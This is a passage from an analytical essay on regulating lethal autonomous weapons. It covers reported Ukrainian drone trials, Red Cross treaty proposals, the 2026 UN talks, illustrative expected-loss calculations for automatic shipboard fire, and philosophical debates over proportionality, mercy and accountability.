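That is encouraging but weak evidence. Fedorov was speaking for the side that ran the tests, and outsiders can check very little in the territory where they took place. The number of tests also matters. If there were twenty independent tests and no civilian deaths, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with civilians being killed in up to about 14 percent of attacks.

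An earlier Ukrainian trial may have killed soldiers. According to Particle News' *ukrainian maker says fully autonomous drones killed soldiers in 2024 test*, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the drone company Aero Center, told reporters in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had flown in a preprogrammed "Terminator" mode, with no live video link or human control in the final phase. Reconnaissance later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed truck, he said. This is a manufacturer's claim, reported on a news-summary site without independent confirmation. The same page reports that Ukraine's official doctrine bans fully autonomous targeting in the final stage, so the trial, if it happened, was either an exception or a breach. It would be more troubling than an attack on a fuel store, because nobody could have called the drones off if the soldiers had tried to surrender.

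### What the Red Cross wants banned

The Red Cross wants a treaty banning two kinds of autonomous weapon outright. One is any weapon whose effects its users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, which would probably include weapons that keep learning after activation. The other is any weapon designed or used to attack people directly.

The treaty would allow the remaining weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also limit the area they cover, how long they operate and the number of engagements. A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off as far as feasible, and a weapon that nobody could switch off would need a reliable way to destroy or disable itself.

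Some of these ideas date back to at least 1907, when states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. States restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996, and in 1997 most of them decided that restrictions were not enough for mines triggered by people and banned those. The Red Cross concludes from this that it is better to act early, as states did when they banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, it may already be too late to act that early on autonomous weapons that attack people.

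The Red Cross says its limits largely match present practice, because armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and under supervision. The rule on civilian presence would still be difficult for ships. A captain in a busy strait may need to use automatic fire while airliners pass overhead, and a treaty would have to settle whether an airliner at 10,000 metres is "present" when a gun fires at a missile 4 metres above the water.

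The rule is also stricter than proportionality, which permits some expected civilian harm. The Red Cross justifies the rule by arguing that a commander cannot properly weigh the harm from a strike whose time, place and target are all unknown. This argument is persuasive for a two-hour search over farmland, but less so for a 12-minute search of a depot the commander has just surveyed.

Under these limits, the reported Zaporizhzhia attack would have been illegal because propane tanks are not military by nature, and also because civilians were nearby. Existing law probably prohibited it too, but under the treaty investigators would no longer have to find out how the Ukrainian army used the station or what the Russian commander expected. They would still have to show that the drone chose its own target, which is the hardest part of this case to prove.

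### States that prefer existing law

Governments that oppose a new treaty argue that the law of war already covers these weapons. The Red Cross agrees, and thinks that a rigorous legal review of each new weapon should produce many of the limits it wants. The law already forbids armies to use a weapon that cannot be directed at a military objective. In the opponents' view, a treaty would therefore add little for states that obey the law, and its wider bans could forbid some lawful uses.

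Turkey accepted the UN experts' text in September only on the understanding that it "does not in of itself create new legal obligations", according to a UN transcript. India wants rules about how these weapons are used and what effects they have, without a blanket ban on military AI, Outlook India reports. The United States limits area and time in its own policy, Directive 3000.09, but has opposed binding international rules.

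The Red Cross replies that states draw different conclusions from the same rules. One army might consider a two-hour window near a village lawful while another might allow only 12 minutes, and no text rules out either choice. That is a good argument for more specific law. But if a treaty required "limits on duration" without giving a figure, or at least a method for setting one, the two armies could still differ almost as much as before.

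### The UN talks

States have discussed these weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision.

A group of government experts worked on elements of a possible agreement for the last three of those years. Its provisional draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair later told delegates that it had adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, gave the number of countries as 128 and said the text was not yet public.

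Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the text from the campaigners' side. The text affirms that complying with international law requires human judgement and control, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only the law of war instead of all international law.

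The loss of predictability and reliability matters most for the limits in this section. Without a trustworthy false-match rate, a commander cannot judge the risk, even after setting the exact area and time window.

In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження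 автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports, citing the Guardian, that Russia also drew out the proceedings. It lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, even though Ukraine is testing such weapons itself.

The conference agreed that the experts should spend two more years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity.

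Both descriptions are fair. The experts now have a mandate to write an instrument, but the states that prevented a commitment to binding rules in November can do so again in 2028. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably get a stricter treaty, but the United States and Russia joined neither of those earlier treaties.

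## Whether the weighing can be justified

The simplest argument for automatic fire is that it saves more lives than it costs. Put as an expected-loss rule, a captain should switch to automatic if

leakers prevented × loss from each > added false engagements × loss from each

A false engagement is an attack on something that is not a lawful or intended target, such as an airliner. Only the false engagements that automation adds count, because a crew firing manually also makes mistakes.

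### Lives saved and lives lost

In an invented example, ten missiles attack a group of warships. 30 percent of them get through under manual control, and 5 percent under automatic control. If each hit kills 20 sailors, automatic fire saves 10 × 0.25 × 20 = 50 lives. Forty friendly jets with two crew each are flying nearby, and automatic mode makes the ships 0.4 percentage points more likely to shoot down each one. The expected loss among aircrew is 40 × 0.004 × 2 = 0.32 lives. A captain who stayed in manual to protect the aircrew would lose about 156 sailors for each airman saved.

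Ten airliners carrying 290 people each, the number who died on Iran Air Flight 655, would add 10 × 0.004 × 290 = 11.6 expected deaths at the same added error rate, bringing the total to about 11.9. Automatic fire is still clearly better against ten missiles. Against two missiles it saves only 10 lives and is now the worse choice, although the machine is exactly as accurate as before. The airliners are a fifth of the aircraft but account for 97 percent of the expected deaths from error.

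The captain may also have to activate automatic fire before knowing whether an attack is coming. If the chance of a ten-missile raid during that time is 10 percent, the expected saving falls to 5 lives, but the danger to airliners passing overhead stays the same. The chance of a raid would have to reach about 24 percent to justify the risk. Good settings can matter more than the number of missiles. If the captain sets a height limit that removes nine-tenths of the danger to airliners, the expected loss falls to about 1.5 lives, and a 3 percent chance of a raid is enough to justify the risk.

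*An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* argues that such weapons can "enhance the ethical use of force" if they have experienced operators and suitable controls. The example supports this claim for a heavy raid in fairly empty skies, but the argument depends on numbers that a captain may not have.

### If the error rate is wrong

The added error of 0.4 points would probably come from trials, and the error in battle may be higher. In the Green Flag exercise of 1988, losing IFF and radio multiplied Patriot's simulated errors about eightfold. An eightfold increase here would raise the added error to 3.2 points and the expected deaths to about 95, nearly twice the number of lives automatic fire saves against ten missiles.

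A supporter of automatic fire can reply that jamming may confuse the crew as badly as the machine, in which case the added error would stay the same or shrink. That is possible, but leak rates in battle are just as uncertain.

It is more useful to ask how far the added error could exceed the trial figure before automatic fire would kill more people than it saved. With ten missiles and only the friendly jets nearby, the added error could reach 62.5 points. With the airliners there too, the limit is about 1.7 points, roughly four times the trial figure. A captain who does not know the error rate well can still be fairly confident that automatic fire would save lives on balance in the first case, but not in the second.

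Trial results should also transfer better to some places than others. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little clutter. In a city street, he argues, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and the enemy is trying to look like everyone else. By that standard, a busy strait is harder for these weapons than open ocean but easier than a city street.

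### One fault in every ship

The expected-loss rule also treats two different dangers as equal. If errors are independent and ten airliners pass, there is a 4 percent chance that the ships wrongly shoot one down, and almost no chance that they shoot down several. But suppose the error comes from a software fault that appears in 0.4 percent of activations and makes the system label every airliner as a missile. The expected loss is still 11.6 lives, but the danger is now a rare disaster that kills 2,900 people. If every ship in the fleet runs the same software, the same conditions could cause the fault on several ships at once.

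Crews can share mistakes too, as the Patriot crews near Karbala did, but a shared software fault has a partial remedy. If the crew switches off automatic fire after the first false engagement, the fault destroys one airliner instead of ten, and expected deaths fall from 11.6 to 1.16. If the errors were independent, this precaution would save almost nobody, because a second error would be unlikely anyway.

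The precaution works only if someone recognises the first error before the next shot, which the Gettysburg's crew failed to do. It also weakens the fleet's defence, because more missiles will get through if one ship's mistake makes twenty ships return to manual control. An enemy who learns how to cause the mistake can exploit this. Running different software on different ships would reduce the danger, but the navy would have to test each version.

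### When commanders create the emergency

Comparing manual with automatic fire assumes that these are the only choices. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, warns against a similar assumption in land warfare. He compares fighting house to house with bombing from a distance, but points out that an army might also withdraw, wait or go round the building. Leaving out these options can make the military necessity look greater than it is.

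If a radar aircraft gave the ships enough warning to cut the manual leak rate from 30 to 10 percent, automatic fire would save only 10 × 0.05 × 20 = 10 lives against ten missiles, fewer than the 11.9 deaths it would be expected to cause. Four-fifths of the original benefit therefore depends on the ships not having the aircraft.

The captain cannot bring the aircraft back once the missiles appear, and refusing automatic fire would make sailors die because of someone else's planning. So switching on automatic fire may be right at that moment, even if the emergency was avoidable. Whoever withheld the aircraft is to blame for any deaths among the passengers as well as the sailors. If the captain caused the emergency by sailing close to shore for no good reason, the captain is also responsible for that decision.

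Better defences can also tempt governments to take more risks. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller says the most persuasive objection to these weapons is that they make war easier to start by reducing the number of lives lost. He adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. Responding to a related argument in *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) says that states would still have to treat war as a last resort. That is a good account of their duty, but it gives little assurance that they will fulfil it. An admiral who trusts automatic fire may likewise send ships into a strait they would otherwise have avoided, and the system in the example would then be saving lives partly from a danger it had helped to create.

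### How many sailors for one passenger

The rule counts every life equally, whereas proportionality does not trade soldiers' lives for civilians' one for one. As a guide to prudence, the rule can still be adjusted to give civilian lives extra weight. If a passenger counts as much as w sailors, automatic fire is better when the number of lives it saves exceeds 0.32 + 11.6 × w. The table gives the value of w at which automatic fire stops being better.

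| Missiles | Sailors saved | Automatic fire is better if a passenger counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | less than 0.8 sailors |
| 3 | 15 | less than 1.3 sailors |
| 10 | 50 | less than 4.3 sailors |

People can disagree a good deal about how much weight the crew's lives should get and still reach the same decision with ten missiles, but with two or three the decision depends on whether a captain may value the crew slightly more than strangers or must value them slightly less.

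Philosophers have argued over this question mainly in connection with Israel's wars. In 2005 Asa Kasher, a philosopher at Tel Aviv University, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, published a code of ethics for fighting terrorists. *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels* (Bohrer and Osiel, 2013) reports that under this code a state should protect its own civilians and others under its control first, then its soldiers, and then foreign civilians outside its control. A soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, so the state still has a duty to protect his life.

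The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer answered with four imagined cases, which Luban recounts. In each, Hezbollah has seized a kibbutz and Israeli soldiers must retake it. The civilians inside are Israelis in the first case, American supporters of Israel in the second, American protesters against Israel in the third, and Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought as human shields in the fourth. Margalit and Walzer conclude that the soldiers must accept the same risks for all of them, whatever their nationality or opinions. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* criticises this view and calls it the "as-if" thesis because it requires a commander to judge the acceptable harm as if the civilians were his own country's citizens.

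In a June 2009 exchange with Margalit and Walzer in The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin denied that they simply put "our" soldiers before "their" civilians. They agreed that an army must accept some burden to try to spare civilians, but said that this need not include danger to soldiers. They wrote that Israel had made more than 150,000 warning calls during its Gaza operation of 2008–09. Margalit and Walzer replied that some people never leave, because they are old or ill, are caring for someone who is, or have nowhere to go. The army therefore has to find out who is still there, which usually puts soldiers at risk.

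Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, later gave a fuller defence. A soldier may ask what justifies each danger the state orders him to face. They argue that fighting the enemy is sufficient justification, but that reducing harm to the enemy's neighbours beyond what the mission requires is not. Walzer had asked soldiers to accept "some risk", a phrase Kasher and Yadlin consider too vague for an order. They also place the main responsibility for civilian deaths on fighters who hide among civilians.

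The complaint about vagueness is weak, since armies already put figures on risk, as with the 0.1 percent threshold for air strikes close to friendly troops. The soldier's question is harder to dismiss, but Luban points out that a proportionality rule would be pointless if protecting soldiers had absolute weight. He adds that people can prejudge the argument by their choice of words. Bombing from a distance sounds cowardly to those who expect soldiers to take risks for civilians, while fighting at close quarters sounds heroic to those who don't.

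Bohrer and Osiel think the right answer depends on the level of command. A company rescuing a captured comrade, a division commander choosing between bombers and infantry, and a government deciding on war face different questions. This seems true of automatic fire too. A captain under attack can decide little except the control mode, while an admiral can move the ships and a government can close the airspace.

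Kasher and Yadlin's reasons apply poorly to airline passengers, who do not live beside enemy fighters and have had no warning they could act on. Some may be the captain's fellow citizens, whom the code ranks above the crew. The as-if thesis gives a more practical test, which is whether the captain would activate automatic fire if every airliner were full of his own country's citizens. The thesis does not require states to treat foreigners equally in everything. In a later exchange with Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues, Margalit and Walzer said that the United States owes health care to its own citizens but not to Afghans. Their thesis concerns people whom an army endangers, and a ship set to fire automatically endangers passengers of every nationality.

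### What soldiers have agreed to

Killing a friendly pilot by mistake may seem easier to justify than killing a passenger, because the pilot has accepted danger. A letter to The New York Review of Books made a narrower claim, that being killed is an occupational risk for professional soldiers but not for conscripts. Kasher and Yadlin doubt that volunteering settles much. They argue that a volunteer has not agreed to every use the state might make of him, just as volunteering for slavery would not make slavery acceptable.

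A better argument is that the pilot also benefits from the defence. Suppose 5,000 people serve in the group of ships and automatic fire saves 50 lives in a ten-missile raid, cutting each person's risk of death by an average of one percentage point. For a pilot who is on board during nine raids in ten and flying during the tenth, automatic fire lowers the risk by an average of 0.9 points per raid, while friendly fire raises it by an average of only 0.04 points. Before knowing where he would be, he would have good reason to choose automatic fire, but a passenger flying past has no such reason.

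This makes the deaths of friendly aircrew easier to justify as a calculated risk, but it does not excuse carelessness. The argument gives the pilot reason to accept the errors that remain after the navy has repaired the IFF, planned return routes and told the watch who is still flying, but not errors that a radio call would have prevented. It is also weaker for pilots from an allied force whose base the ships are not protecting, and for conscripts, who did not choose to serve.

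### Whether a machine may decide to kill

Some critics would object to automatic fire even if it saved lives on every count. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a machine without morality or mortality cannot do justice to the gravity of taking a life, and that a person should decide afresh each time. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) argues that handing important moral reasoning to machines damages human dignity, and that dignity is the reason the law of war exists.

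Heller replies that the machine carries out targeting rules that people gave it and decides nothing itself, so when it kills, a person has decided to kill. The Red Cross has objected that the person intends attacks on a type of target somewhere in an area, but not each particular attack. Heller answers that armed forces have long fought this way. A Mark 46 torpedo dropped from a helicopter seeks any submarine in range, and soldiers who fire a barrage aim at a space without knowing who is in it.

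Heller's reply works well when the weapon hits what its users wanted to hit, but less well when it hits something else by mistake. The captain decided to destroy missiles, and nobody decided to destroy an airliner. When a soldier shoots the wrong person, at least someone looked at the target and judged it, however badly. But that difference may not matter much to the victims, since a person decided to fire on Flight 655 and it is hard to see how that respected the passengers' dignity more.

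The objection is strongest when the intended target is a person, and has almost no force when the target is an uncrewed missile. A crewed aircraft flying towards the ship is a harder case, because the pilot is a person who may be about to turn away.

Saxon and Ramos hold nearly opposite views on when a person must decide. Saxon wants people to make the decision when military necessity conflicts with humanity, but thinks they are not needed for instinctive decisions, such as those in close-quarters combat. Ramos thinks people are indispensable in close combat because soldiers have to read intentions from small signs. Ramos has the better argument about close combat, since a fast decision can still involve a moral choice, such as whether to fire at a figure in a window who may be holding a rifle or a broom. Both views could allow automatic fire at missiles over an empty sea, Saxon's because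 the decision is nearly a reflex and Ramos's because there is little for the system to misidentify.

### The freedom to hold fire

A machine also cannot feel mercy. Heller answers that the law does not require mercy towards an enemy soldier who is still able to fight. He adds that compassion cannot save people whom soldiers kill by mistake, and cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. The captain of the Vincennes could have shown mercy, but he shot down an airliner because he mistook it for a fighter jet.

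Heller also questions whether mercy is always good. In an example he takes from Walzer, British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was displeased, because the German could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the man might have gone on to kill prisoners or Jews.

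Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that machines may follow the law better than people. But the law permits soldiers to kill lawful targets without obliging them to, so a soldier can use less force than it allows. They worry that an autonomous weapon would systematically use force up to the legal limit. They consider the freedom to refrain part of human dignity, and argue that an army could obey every rule and still lose the humanitarian spirit behind them.

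Heller's figures suggest that this freedom could matter. He says that nearly 90 percent of soldiers will kill in combat when they are entitled to, and treats restraint by the rest as a mere possibility. But if a thousand soldiers each had one enemy in their sights, about a hundred of those enemies would live. Some would survive because a soldier was afraid or hesitated, rather than out of mercy, and sparing them might lead to other deaths later. Still, a weapon that fired whenever the law allowed would kill noticeably more people.

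A commander could program some restraint in advance, for example by setting a weapon not to attack soldiers who are retreating. That would answer part of the objection, since the commander would be choosing to do less than the law allows. But programmed restraint could not reproduce what happened at Anzio, where the soldiers responded to one particular man. Keeping a person in the process does not guarantee restraint either, because an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a name on a list is free to refuse but has little reason to consider it.

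For the captain, the argument applies mainly to crewed aircraft, since nobody owes mercy to a missile. A captain who could lawfully shoot at an approaching fighter may choose to send one more warning and accept the risk. With automatic fire active, the system may fire before anyone can make that choice. This is a reason to limit automatic fire to targets that fly too low and too fast to be crewed.

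### Who answers for a foreseeable error

In August 2009, Ramos was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and a machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

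Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them. His story is poor evidence that a person would make fewer mistakes than a machine, because he had experienced soldiers and several sources of information and still got it wrong. He says software that flagged contradictions might have helped. His story is better evidence of what people would lose if nobody could say afterwards that the decision had been theirs.

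Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would leave gaps in accountability, so that a war crime could occur with no one criminally responsible. Heller accepts some of this, but says it counts against the weapons only if the gaps are larger than those with soldiers. A person is responsible if they use such a weapon to commit a war crime, or activate it knowing that a crime is virtually certain. Under customary law, recklessly ignoring the risk is sometimes enough, although the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

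Most foreseeable errors would fall outside these categories. In the earlier example, one activation near ten airliners adds about a 4 percent chance of shooting one down, which is far from virtual certainty. Over a hundred such activations, the chance of at least one shootdown is about 98 percent. The government that fields the weapon can therefore be almost sure that it will eventually destroy an airliner, though no captain can expect this on a particular day. Even the government's knowledge is not the same as intent to attack civilians, so criminal law might not apply to anyone. This gap is not new, since no court tried anyone from the Vincennes either.

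Phillips, writing mainly about the decision to start a war, says that responsibility becomes uncertain when no person takes part in a weapon's decisions. On a ship, however, a person takes part by switching the system on. The fairest arrangement is to treat switching it on as the captain's decision to fire at everything the settings allow, and then divide blame according to what each person knew and could have changed.

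Suppose the system shoots down an airliner that was on a published route. If the captain knew about the route and did not exclude it from the settings, the captain is mainly to blame. If engineers had found a fault that made airliners look like missiles and nobody told the ship, whoever withheld the warning is more to blame than the captain. If everyone took reasonable care and the error was within the 0.4 percent error rate that officials accepted when they approved the weapon, those officials should have to defend that figure in public. If the manufacturer hid test results, it should answer for that. Several people may share the blame in a real case, so it is important to record the settings, the known faults and who approved each.

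The victims' families should not have to wait for investigators to sort this out. In 1996, eight years after the attack, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting liability. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts" for autonomous weapons, under which states would have to pay for serious harm even if no individual had committed a crime. A government that paid for every such error would also have a reason to make fewer of them.
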